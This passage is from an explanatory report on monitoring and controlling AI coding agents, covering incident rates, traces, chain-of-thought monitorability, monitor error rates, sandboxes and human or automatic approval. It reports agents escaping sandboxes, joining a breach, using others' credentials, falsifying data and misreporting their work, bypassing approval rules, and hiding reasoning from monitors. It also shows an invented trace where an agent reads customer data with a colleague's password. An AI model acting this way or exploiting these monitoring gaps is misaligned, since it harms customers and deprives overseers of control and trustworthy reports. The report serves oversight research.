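None of the three discoveries came from a monitor built to follow the agents' behaviour as they worked. OpenAI had such monitors for most of its internal coding agents but did not run them on these tests. The lack of monitoring is probably the most important difference from the staged deployment, where people watched the model because they expected to learn something.

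### Agents in ordinary use

Incidents are unusual, so they give a poor picture of what most agents do. Anthropic studied ordinary use on a large scale in its report on agent autonomy, published in February 2026. It followed whole Claude Code sessions and also took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from outside programmers' agents.

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, measured from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Very few turns therefore lasted as long as the hour OpenAI's model spent looking for a way out of its sandbox. Tests of up to an hour would be long enough to match nearly all of these turns, but not the long autonomous jobs that developers are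 now building models to do.

People supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. New users let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to watching and intervening. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

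In the sample of tool calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 0.8% is a share of individual actions, and an agent may take hundreds in one job. At the average rate, a job of 200 tool calls would include between one and two irreversible actions. An irreversible action is not necessarily bad, since the user may have wanted the email sent. Claude itself classified the actions, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. Some of the riskiest-looking actions were probably tests.

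The study was also poorly suited to detecting the failures that OpenAI had seen in its long-running model, because Anthropic could not link outside programmers' tool calls into sessions. It had to judge each action separately, so it would have missed a harmful sequence of steps that each looked innocent.

Anthropic's data offer some evidence of agents responding well to a barrier. In 12% of the cases where Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so to ask for missing credentials or access, as OpenAI's model should have done. But Anthropic did not report how often Claude Code found a way around a barrier instead of stopping.

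Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people and reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. With that much use, even a very rare failure would occur regularly.

### Incidents without a denominator

A single incident disproves a claim that something cannot happen. A safety case might assume that agents in separate sandboxes cannot cooperate, or that a blocked agent will give up. The events at OpenAI show that neither assumption holds in general, however many other runs went well. Estimating how often a failure happens is harder, because it requires dividing the number of incidents by the number of comparable runs, and it is difficult to decide which runs are comparable.

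Anthropic reported six cases in 141,006 runs, or about 4 per 100,000, while AISI reported 10 in 122, or about 8,200 per 100,000, which is nearly 2,000 times as many. Both sets of tests included Mythos 5. AISI gave every agent an open internet connection and one hard challenge, whereas Anthropic reviewed a large and varied collection of runs in which a model might have found a connection. AISI also included failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only runs that led to unauthorised access. Neither rate can be used to estimate the other, let alone the rate among paying customers.

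For the Hugging Face breach, METR reports that OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents, so the 700 attackers were between 0.7% and 7% of the total. Even a precise percentage would mean little, because the agents influenced one another. Of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Agents that never found the board didn't have that encouragement. Statistically, the 700 attackers are closer to one event than to 700 separate ones, and a repeat of the test might produce no attackers or several thousand. AISI's count has the same weakness, because later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

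A report of no incidents also needs to include the number of sessions, because that number determines how high the failure rate could still be. In July, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it began restoring access to the long-running model, but it does not say how many sessions there were. If nothing goes wrong in n independent sessions, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is 0.3% after 1,000 sessions and 0.003% after 100,000.

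The count of incidents may be too low. Anthropic found its incidents only when it looked for them, and AISI is still auditing its past tests for similar behaviour. METR's investigation did not cover whether the Hugging Face breach was part of a wider pattern.

The missing safeguards make it harder still to apply these results to products. After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that using ChatGPT's production harness and instructions could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found. These are the developers' own assessments, and OpenAI's technical report calls the experiments behind its figure preliminary, but the incidents clearly should not be read as failure rates for products on sale. They should not be dismissed as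 artificial either, because running powerful models without the usual safeguards was common practice in testing, and the organisations the agents attacked had not agreed to take part.

OpenAI's new test shows how a developer can estimate a failure rate after an incident, by rebuilding the situation in which the failure occurred and running it many times, with and without each safeguard. To forecast the rate in real use, the developer also needs to know what share of the work puts an agent in that situation, with valid credentials, a task it cannot finish and hours to keep trying. Studies of ordinary use could measure that share, but Anthropic's did not.

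## What do traces record, and what can be inferred from them?

Someone has to examine the records of agents' runs in real use to find out how often the agents are blocked while they have access to valid credentials, and what they do next. The following trace, which is invented and shortened, shows the coding agent repairing the invoice test.

| Time | Entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Request | Repair the failing invoice test |
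| 09:14:02 | Model version | Coder 4, build of 1 September, in harness 2.7 |
| 09:14:09 | Reasoning | The totals differ by a cent. Real invoices would show which way to round, and there is a password in the team's messages. |
| 09:14:11 | Tool call | Terminal |
| 09:14:11 | Arguments | Log in to the customer database with that password and read the last 20 invoices |
| 09:14:11 | Permission decision | Allowed automatically by a rule covering all terminal commands |
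| 09:14:12 | Result | 20 rows with customers' names and amounts |
| 09:16:40 | Tool call and result | Edit the rounding function; file saved |
| 09:17:05 | Tool call and result | Run all tests; all pass |
| 09:17:20 | Final message | I fixed the rounding error, and all tests pass. |

The command's arguments and result show that the agent opened the database. The permission entry shows that a general rule allowed the command and that nobody approved it at the time. The reasoning suggests why the agent did it. Without a record of the model version, the company could not tell whether a later incident involved the same model.

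Even a complete trace omits conversations that happen outside the harness. The engineer may have told a colleague over lunch that the agent could use the database. If the trace contains no permission to use the password, a reader therefore can't conclude that nobody gave any.

The agent's final message is true, but an engineer who read only that message would not learn about the database. Agents' reports can also be false. OpenAI tested coding agents on tasks selected to elicit dishonest reports, such as claiming to have checked work when they had not. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

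Questioning an agent afterwards may not reveal what it did. In a simulated research job that Apollo Research set up, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and it repeated the false claims to a person in response to some follow-up questions. A record that the harness writes where the agent cannot edit it does not depend on the agent's honesty or memory.

### Spans and shared formats

Engineers usually store a trace as a set of *spans*. Each span records one operation, with its start time, end time and labelled details. It also records which larger operation it belongs to, so the spans of one run form a tree. In the invoice example, the top span covers the whole repair, and the spans below it each cover one model call or tool use. The database login would be a span about one second long.

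OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, is developing common names for the details that traces record. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* uses `invoke_agent` for running an agent, `chat` for calling a model and `execute_tool` for using a tool. Common names make it easier for a company to run one monitor over agents from several suppliers.

The conventions guarantee little about a trace's content. For an agent's run, they always require only the operation type and the model provider's name. They require the model's name, the agent's version and a conversation identifier only when available, and recording the messages is optional. A trace can therefore follow the conventions without containing any of the text that went into the model. Even the provider's name can be wrong, because several companies offer their models through an OpenAI-style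 interface, and the recording software may be unable to identify the company behind it.

The field names are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in five successive versions, one of which renamed the field for the provider. OpenTelemetry advises existing tools to keep producing the older format by default, so a monitor that looks for the new name may find nothing. In June 2026 the project moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they were still in development on 21 August and had no official release.

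### Recorded, read and judged

When a company says it found no misuse, there may have been none. It is also possible that the company did not record the run, that nobody read the record, or that whoever read it misjudged it.

Traces can be incomplete. Some requests reach OpenAI without a lasting conversation identifier, so its monitor can check each request but cannot join them into a trajectory. Outside users of Astra receive summaries of the model's reasoning instead of the original text. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on long simulated hacking tasks, up to 80% of these summaries were missing.

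The Hugging Face breach involved the other two failures. OpenAI did not run its monitors on those tests, and the staff who looked into an early alert misjudged it.

These losses multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a company records 95% of its agents' runs, its monitor checks 80% of those, and the monitor flags 90% of the misbehaviour in the runs it checks. The company would then detect about 68% of all cases. The true share could be lower, because unrecorded runs are rarely a random sample. They may come from a new product not yet connected to the logging system, where unfamiliar failures are more likely.

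### Why most flags can be wrong

GPT-5.4 hacked the calculator in about 35 of every 100,000 turns. Suppose that a monitor catches 90% of such cases, which is its *recall*, and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent turns, which is its *false-positive rate*. In 100,000 turns it will raise

0.9 × 35 + 0.001 × 99,965 ≈ 31.5 + 100 ≈ 131 flags.

Only about 24% of these flags are correct, although the monitor classifies 99.9% of all turns correctly. Turns that should be flagged are so rare that even a tiny false positive rate makes most flags wrong.

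Whether 24% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. At a million turns a day, reviewers who spent five minutes on each flag would need about 110 hours of work daily. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a high false-positive rate can be acceptable if the system responds to a flag by having the model try again, which causes little disruption. Pausing an agent is more disruptive, and false flags accumulate over long runs. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per turn, an agent that does nothing wrong for 500 turns has about a 39% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent.

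A second, more expensive monitor can check the first one's flags. If it confirms 95% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones, about 35 flags remain, and 86% of them are correct. Recall drops from 90% to 85.5%. This calculation assumes that the second monitor is no more likely to make mistakes on the turns the first one got wrong than on other turns, which is doubtful if both are similar language models.

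A company can estimate prevalence without knowing which flags are right. If p is the true rate of misbehaviour, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

flag rate = R × p + F × (1 − p),

and solving for p gives

p = (flag rate − F) / (R − F).

In the example, this is (0.001315 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) ≈ 0.00035, or 35 per 100,000. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect screening tests.

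When misbehaviour is rare, the prevalence estimate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate, F. Suppose the company believes F is 0.1%. If the monitor actually flags 0.12% of innocent turns, the formula gives 57 cases per 100,000 instead of 35. If it actually flags 0.05%, the formula gives a negative number. To measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value, the company would need about 380,000 turns that it knew to be innocent. Even then, its prevalence estimate would be uncertain by about 11 per 100,000 in either direction.

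An easier method is to have people read the 131 flags, count the 31 or 32 that are right, and divide that count by the recall. The company then doesn't need to know the false-positive rate, but it still needs to know the recall. The monitor misses only three or four cases in 100,000 turns, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 30,000 unflagged turns, on average, to find one missed case. Developers can plant artificial cases and count how many the monitor catches, but this measures recall only for the kinds of misbehaviour they thought to plant.

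### What the written reasoning adds

In the invoice trace, the tool call alone shows the problem, because its arguments include the colleague's password. But an agent that deletes the invoice test may believe the test is obsolete, or it may want to hide the failure. The tool call looks the same either way, though the reasoning may show which it was. OpenAI gives a harder example of a model that deliberately does poor work on safety research. It would be difficult to distinguish from a model that lacks the ability by looking only at its actions.

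*Chain-of-thought monitoring* means checking a model's written reasoning, usually along with its actions, for signs of misbehaviour. A 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gives two reasons why it can work. The first is that a Transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of reasoning steps before it produces the next piece of text. For longer reasoning, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A model may therefore be unable to plan something difficult without leaving written evidence.

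The second reason is that models tend to write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. Some models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their tasks. A monitor can use such remarks when they appear, but models don't have to make them and may stop.

Korbak and colleagues warned that developers could lose both advantages. If training rewards only correct results, the reasoning may drift away from readable English. Rewarding reasoning that looks acceptable may teach a model to write such reasoning while deciding on other grounds. New designs could let models reason at length without writing anything. They also cautioned that innocent-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety, because a model can do some of its reasoning in its activations, which a text monitor can't see.

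The paper asked developers to measure *monitorability*, or how well a monitor can detect what a model is doing, and to publish the results. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two easy-to-run measures. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text includes all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. These measures describe the text and don't directly test whether a monitor would catch misbehaviour.

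*Monitoring monitorability*, by Guan and colleagues (2025), tests that more directly. As OpenAI describes their method, a model performs a task, a monitor answers a question about what it did, and the researchers compare the monitor's answer with the truth. The tests are of three kinds:

- **Intervention:** researchers change something, for example by adding a hint to the prompt, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
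- **Process:** the task has only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that requires certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome:** the monitor has to detect a property of the result that the researchers can check independently, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

In tests that varied what a monitor could read, a monitor that could read the model's reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final answers. Monitors also generally did better when the model reasoned at greater length.

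The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it correctly passes, or the square of their geometric mean. A monitor that flags everything scores zero. The monitor in the earlier calculation would score 0.9 × 0.999, or about 0.90. With a false-positive rate of 1% instead of 0.1%, it would still score 0.89, but at 35 cases per 100,000 turns only 3% of its flags would be right. The score is useful for comparing how readable two models are, but it doesn't show whether a monitor would be practical in ordinary use.

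### Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. On the tests from Guan and colleagues, with some additions, a monitor that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. A monitor that read both reasoning and actions, the kind OpenAI uses on Astra in practice, also generally did worse.

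Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed and was more often empty or nearly empty. When Astra wrote more, most of the gap closed, except in a few tests. For example, on some health questions a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a plausible separate justification and did not mention the change.

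A monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. Part of this improvement was real, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. But in one test the score rose because Astra tried to conceal a leak and did so less successfully than Sol.

Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI's researchers instructed it to, but they found no sign that it could hide reasoning that a task required it to write down.

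That last finding is less reassuring than it would have been a year earlier, because fewer tasks now require written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute measured Astra's time horizon on mathematics problems that the model had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. OpenAI reports 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. The Institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Outside researchers who used a broader set of tasks estimated that Astra's time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes (*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*). Their earlier median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models could pass seven minutes by 2028.

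OpenAI says it has no current plans to offer Astra with its reasoning switched off. The result still weakens the first of Korbak and colleagues' two reasons, since a model that can do half an hour's work without writing out its reasoning can plan more before a monitor has anything to read. Dangerous actions may still be visible in the tool calls, and OpenAI found that highly destructive actions usually gave enough evidence on their own. Losing the written reasoning makes more of a difference when monitoring for deception and deliberately poor work.

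The cause is unclear. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it in training. It also says that changes in Astra's design do not explain the model's greater control over what it writes. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between written words. Outside experts were still worried about the design, mainly because other companies might take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

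### OpenAI's figures for its own coding agents

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors its models internally. Classifiers check the model's activations at every token, and automated investigators that use more compute examine anything suspicious, including the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

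An agent could continue for up to an hour after the system flags something, even if everyone meets the targets. OpenAI's long-running model took about an hour to find a way out of its sandbox. The account gives a target for the delay but doesn't report measured delays or the number of alerts. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

OpenAI has published counts by severity from its simulation of employees' coding tasks. A monitor graded the simulated work, so the counts are not live alerts. The scale runs from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means that a reasonable user would probably not expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it, and severity 4 means that the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan. The table gives the results for three models, including GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September.

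| Model | Tasks | Severity 1 or 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54,218 | 19.46% | 73 (0.135%) | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54,218 | 13.62% | 34 (0.063%) | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 50,319 | 14.80% | 42 (0.083%) | 0 |

Milder flags were therefore less common for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which does not fit the LessWrong post's remark that they were almost exactly as common as before. However, Astra drew more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, and one of its severity-3 cases closely resembles the invoice example. When a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages.

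No severity-4 flag has been correct outside artificial tests of the monitor. This is mildly reassuring, but it means OpenAI has no real examples to check how reliably the monitor would recognise a severity-4 plan.

The monitor's flags fell from 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 34 for Astra. This probably reflects a real decrease in serious cases, but the size of the decrease is uncertain because the monitor relied on the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious cases but only 45% of Astra's, and raised no false flags, the true numbers would be about 81 and 76. Such a large difference in recall seems unlikely because many severe actions are visible in the tool calls, but OpenAI does not report the monitor's recall for either model on these tasks.

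False flags would make the relative difference between the models look smaller than it is. At a hypothetical false-positive rate of 0.05%, each model would have about 27 false flags, leaving 46 correct ones for GPT-5.6 Sol and seven for Astra. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the tasks in which neither model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags.

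### Whose work is in the trace?

A trace detailed enough to reveal password misuse also contains other people's information. The invoice trace includes the engineer's request, a colleague's message, and 20 customers' names and amounts. Unlike the engineer, the customers did not choose to use the agent. If the company stores the whole trace, it creates another copy of data that the agent should not have opened, and everyone who reviews the trace will see that data.

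The company can remove names and passwords before storing the trace, but this may also remove evidence. A reviewer who sees only that the agent used "a credential" cannot tell whether it was the agent's own or a colleague's. Replacing details can also cause false alarms, and OpenAI suspected this had happened in its forecast for GPT-5.5.

How long a company keeps traces matters because problems can take months to surface. If Anthropic had deleted its records after, say, 30 days, its search in July could not have uncovered the break-ins from April. Some of OpenAI's customers have Zero Data Retention agreements, under which OpenAI does not store the content of their requests. Its monitor can still check their agents' work as it happens, but OpenAI says it cannot always explain in detail why it paused a conversation. A company may have less freedom to delete logs that the law requires.

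Aggregated analysis reduces privacy risk by keeping totals and discarding the conversations behind them. A company that counts turns and flags can still follow trends, and it can estimate prevalence from the flag rate and the monitor's two error rates. But once the traces are gone, nobody can check whether a flag was right, run a better monitor on old traces, or reconstruct how a series of harmless-looking steps led to harm. Totals can also identify people when groups are small. If a team of three engineers has one flag for an agent opening the customer database, their colleagues may well guess whose agent it was.

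## How do permissions, sandboxes and approvals change the safety claim?

A trace can show a company, after the fact, that its agent opened the customer database. A runtime control could have refused the login, and a company that has one can make a different safety claim. "The agent will not open the database" is a claim about the model's propensity, while "the system prevents the agent from opening it" and "someone will notice in time" are claims about everything around the model.

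The claim about prevention is easier to test than the claim about detection. An engineer can try to reach the database from the agent's environment and see whether the attempt fails. Evaluation awareness doesn't affect the result, because a network block works the same way whether or not the model recognizes a test. But the result holds only for the route and configuration tested. The claim about detection also depends on someone acting on the alert before the agent does the damage.

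For the agent repairing the invoice test, the usual controls work as follows.

| Control | What it blocks | Cost | Record that would show it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Reading invoices through the agent's own account | Someone has to maintain the rules, and the agent can't use real invoices when it needs them | Refused requests, including deliberate trials |
| Separate identity | Approving its own change under an engineer's name, if the rule counts only people's approvals | More accounts to manage, and a wait for a person | Every action logged under the agent's name and the requester's |
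| Sandbox and network limits | Connecting to the database, even with a colleague's password | Jobs that need the network fail until someone adds an exception | Log of blocked connections and file changes |
| Human approval | Actions that the reviewer recognises as harmful | Interruptions, delay and fatigue | Share of planted harmful requests that people refuse |
| Automatic review | Actions that a second model judges unauthorised | Some computing and delay, and some harmless actions refused | Error rates on real actions that people have labelled |
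| Stopping and undoing | Further steps after a warning, and file edits that someone can reverse | Lost work when the alarm is false | Time from first harmful action to stop, and rehearsed restorations |

### Written rules and enforced limits

Telling an agent not to touch the customer database is different from denying it access, though instructions can have a large effect. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* reports that when researchers removed one sentence telling Claude Code to get the user's consent, the share of runs in which it went beyond the request rose from 0% to 17.1%.

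An agent can disregard an instruction. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks of work with coding agents at the London start-up where Manji is technical lead. One agent merged two code changes after being told to do research and take no action. Manji's team later wrote 45 corrections for its agents to read. Three were fully backed by a technical mechanism, and 35 existed only as text.

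An enforced limit blocks a forbidden action even if the model attempts it. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a small study of coding agents, a gate refused forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps, all from the same agent product. Without the gate, agents working under a neutral rules file crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. These numbers are too small to establish a rate, but runs without the gate help show whether an empty refusal log means that no agent attempted a forbidden action or that the gate failed to recognise the attempts.

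A sandbox has to limit both files and network connections, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains. An agent with an open network connection can send out any password it can read, and one with free access to files can escape the sandbox and get onto the network. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has network access off by default. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI (2026) allows expected internet destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Administrators set requirements that users cannot override, and the logs include approval decisions and the connections the network filter allowed or refused.

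Sandboxes can also save time. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask before acting within the boundary. But if the invoice test needs an outside tax service, it will fail until someone allows the connection, and each exception permits more than the task requires. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* concludes that allowing a domain means allowing everything an agent can do through it, including uploads.

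Isolation can also make agents harder to monitor. Anthropic's agent for office work, Claude Cowork, runs code in a virtual machine that customers' security software cannot monitor, so administrators have to retrieve event logs afterwards. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) complains that sandboxing products rarely have documentation thorough enough for him to judge how far to trust them, though he praises Anthropic's account of its sandboxing.

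### Who approved the change?

An agent that uses an engineer's account can reach everything the engineer can, and the logs show only the engineer's name. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker of KloudStax recommends that agents always have their own identity. When an agent works for one person, each request should identify both the agent and the person, and the agent should be able to do only what both are allowed to do. He also recommends separating permission to propose a change from permission to apply it, and giving agents only short-lived credentials.

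Manji's company required someone other than the author to approve each change to the main code. In his records, all 263 changes made by people or their agents between 3 and 16 October 2026 met this requirement. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Sometimes he had made the decision and the agent passed it on, and sometimes he had left it to the agent, but neither he nor the platform recorded which.

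The same account could turn off the protection. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change, and restored the rule ten seconds later.

Separate accounts are not enough to prevent this, because on GitHub an identity that can open a proposed change can also submit reviews. Manji therefore suggests counting only approvals from a list of people, and letting only people change the protection rules. His figures come from one start-up with three engineers, so the 27% can't be generalized to other companies. But any company whose agents share people's accounts could have the same gap in its records.

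### What a person's approval is worth

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't show whether people are reviewing requests carefully. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of requests, and someone who approves everything without reading it will approve 100%. The approval rate therefore can't support a claim that a person is in control, and the company needs to know how often people refuse dangerous requests.

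Anthropic had a research vendor test whether people refuse dangerous commands when asked to approve them, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

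Such human review only slightly reduces the share of dangerous requests. If 100 of every 100,000 requests are dangerous, and people refuse 3% of all requests and 13.6% of the dangerous ones, about 89 of every 100,000 requests they approve will still be dangerous.

Anthropic published the result to justify replacing manual approval, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. People may be more careful with their own files, but a survey of 203 developers gives some reason to doubt this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was still 61%. An engineer who studies every line of the invoice repair may therefore have approved the database login without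 reading it.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy use might lead people both to hear of more incidents and to approve more requests. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited their agents' actions. The sample was not representative, and respondents described their own habits.

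Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Many of those rejections probably concern taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people pay more attention to a few substantial requests than to many small ones. An engineer might well reject a plan to check the rounding against real customers' invoices, then approve the same step without noticing it when it appears as the thirtieth terminal command.

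### Automatic review of proposed actions

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because those might lead the classifier to a bad decision. A fast first check flags doubtful actions, and a slower second check reasons about the flagged actions.

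Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and reported that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

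Many actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without this check, partly because people can review such edits later. The classifier would examine a terminal command that opened the customer database, but not an edit that made the invoice test always pass.

Later results vary with the choice of cases, so no single figure describes the classifier's accuracy. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study with paid testers. In a pilot with Apollo Research that used deliberate attacks, improvements reduced its miss rate from 12% to 7%. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios in which it missed 81%. A company would have to judge which of these tests most resembles its own work.

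Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their mode, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work.

OpenAI's counterpart for Codex, Auto-review, examines only requests to go beyond the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual review.

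In tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. It would have refused about 0.9% of the requests that users had approved, but some of those refusals may have been right, because people approve requests so readily. Its 9.7% miss rate can't be compared directly with Claude Code's 17%, because OpenAI used artificial cases and Anthropic used real ones.

Automatic review is becoming normal. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions of Claude Code. Thomas reports in *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement* that GitHub's coding agent gained a similar option on 26 October 2026. This option approves clearly safe requests and leaves the rest to a person. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live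 systems themselves.

### Stopping a run and undoing it

An agent can continue its run after a refusal. Claude Code gives the agent the reason and tells it to look for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and asks the user, which limits how long a blocked agent can keep trying.

Only some harms can be undone. Version control, which stores earlier versions of files, can restore a deleted invoice test, but nothing can take back customers' names once the agent has sent them to an outside service.

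Agents can also act faster than anyone can respond. At Manji's company, one agent merged seven changes in 58 seconds. Automatic tests of the merged version began 8 to 11 minutes later for six of them. All six passed, and the changes went into working copies that the company's rules deliberately left unprotected. On a live system, a failed test would have come too late to prevent the merge, so the company would have had to undo it.

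### How much gets past the safeguards?

Suppose that agents make 10 harmful attempts in every 100,000 runs. Safeguards cover 85% of the runs and stop 90% of the attempts in them. (The figures are invented.) The number that gets through is

10 × (1 − 0.85 × 0.90) = 2.35.

Of these, 1.5 occur in runs without safeguards, and the safeguards miss the other 0.85.

This calculation assumes that harmful attempts are as common in covered runs as in uncovered ones. If a share s of the attempts occurs in covered runs, the result is

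10 × (1 − 0.9s).

With s at 85%, 2.35 attempts get through. If only half of the attempts occur in covered runs, 5.5 get through, and if none do, all 10 get through. The 15,000 uncovered runs could easily contain all ten harmful attempts, and the company could still truthfully report 85% coverage and a 90% success rate. The 2.35 estimate can also be too high. If a company covers its riskiest work first, every attempt might occur in covered runs, and then only one would get through.

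Coverage and misbehaviour may be related. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. Users may prefer to bypass them for long jobs, which also give a blocked agent more time to get round a barrier. An agent trying to avoid notice would deliberately choose uncovered actions.

Two safeguards on the same run may also fail together. In Anthropic's study, auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. People caught only six of those 116, though they would have caught about 16 at their usual refusal rate of 13.6%. Using both safeguards would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to just 89.6%. Multiplying their miss rates would have overstated this gain.

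### Do controls justify using imperfect models?

The case for relying on controls is that an engineer can verify that a database connection is blocked, but nobody can yet verify a model's aims. A hard limit works against careless users, mistaken agents and outside attackers, so the developer doesn't have to predict which of them will cause trouble. Waiting for a flawless model would also mean giving up much useful work, and companies already limit what their employees can access. This argument doesn't justify every release, and in April 2026 Anthropic didn't ship Claude Mythos Preview because it considered the damage the model could do too great.

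The argument against controls is that they give developers a reason to deploy models they know to be misaligned, and to keep extending those models' access. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, and that such access is now routine. The safeguards in the example above reduce harm per run by 76.5%, but total harm will still be greater than it was without them if the company responds by running its agents more than 4.3 times as often. Blocked attempts also cause no visible damage, so developers are under less pressure to find out why the model keeps making them.

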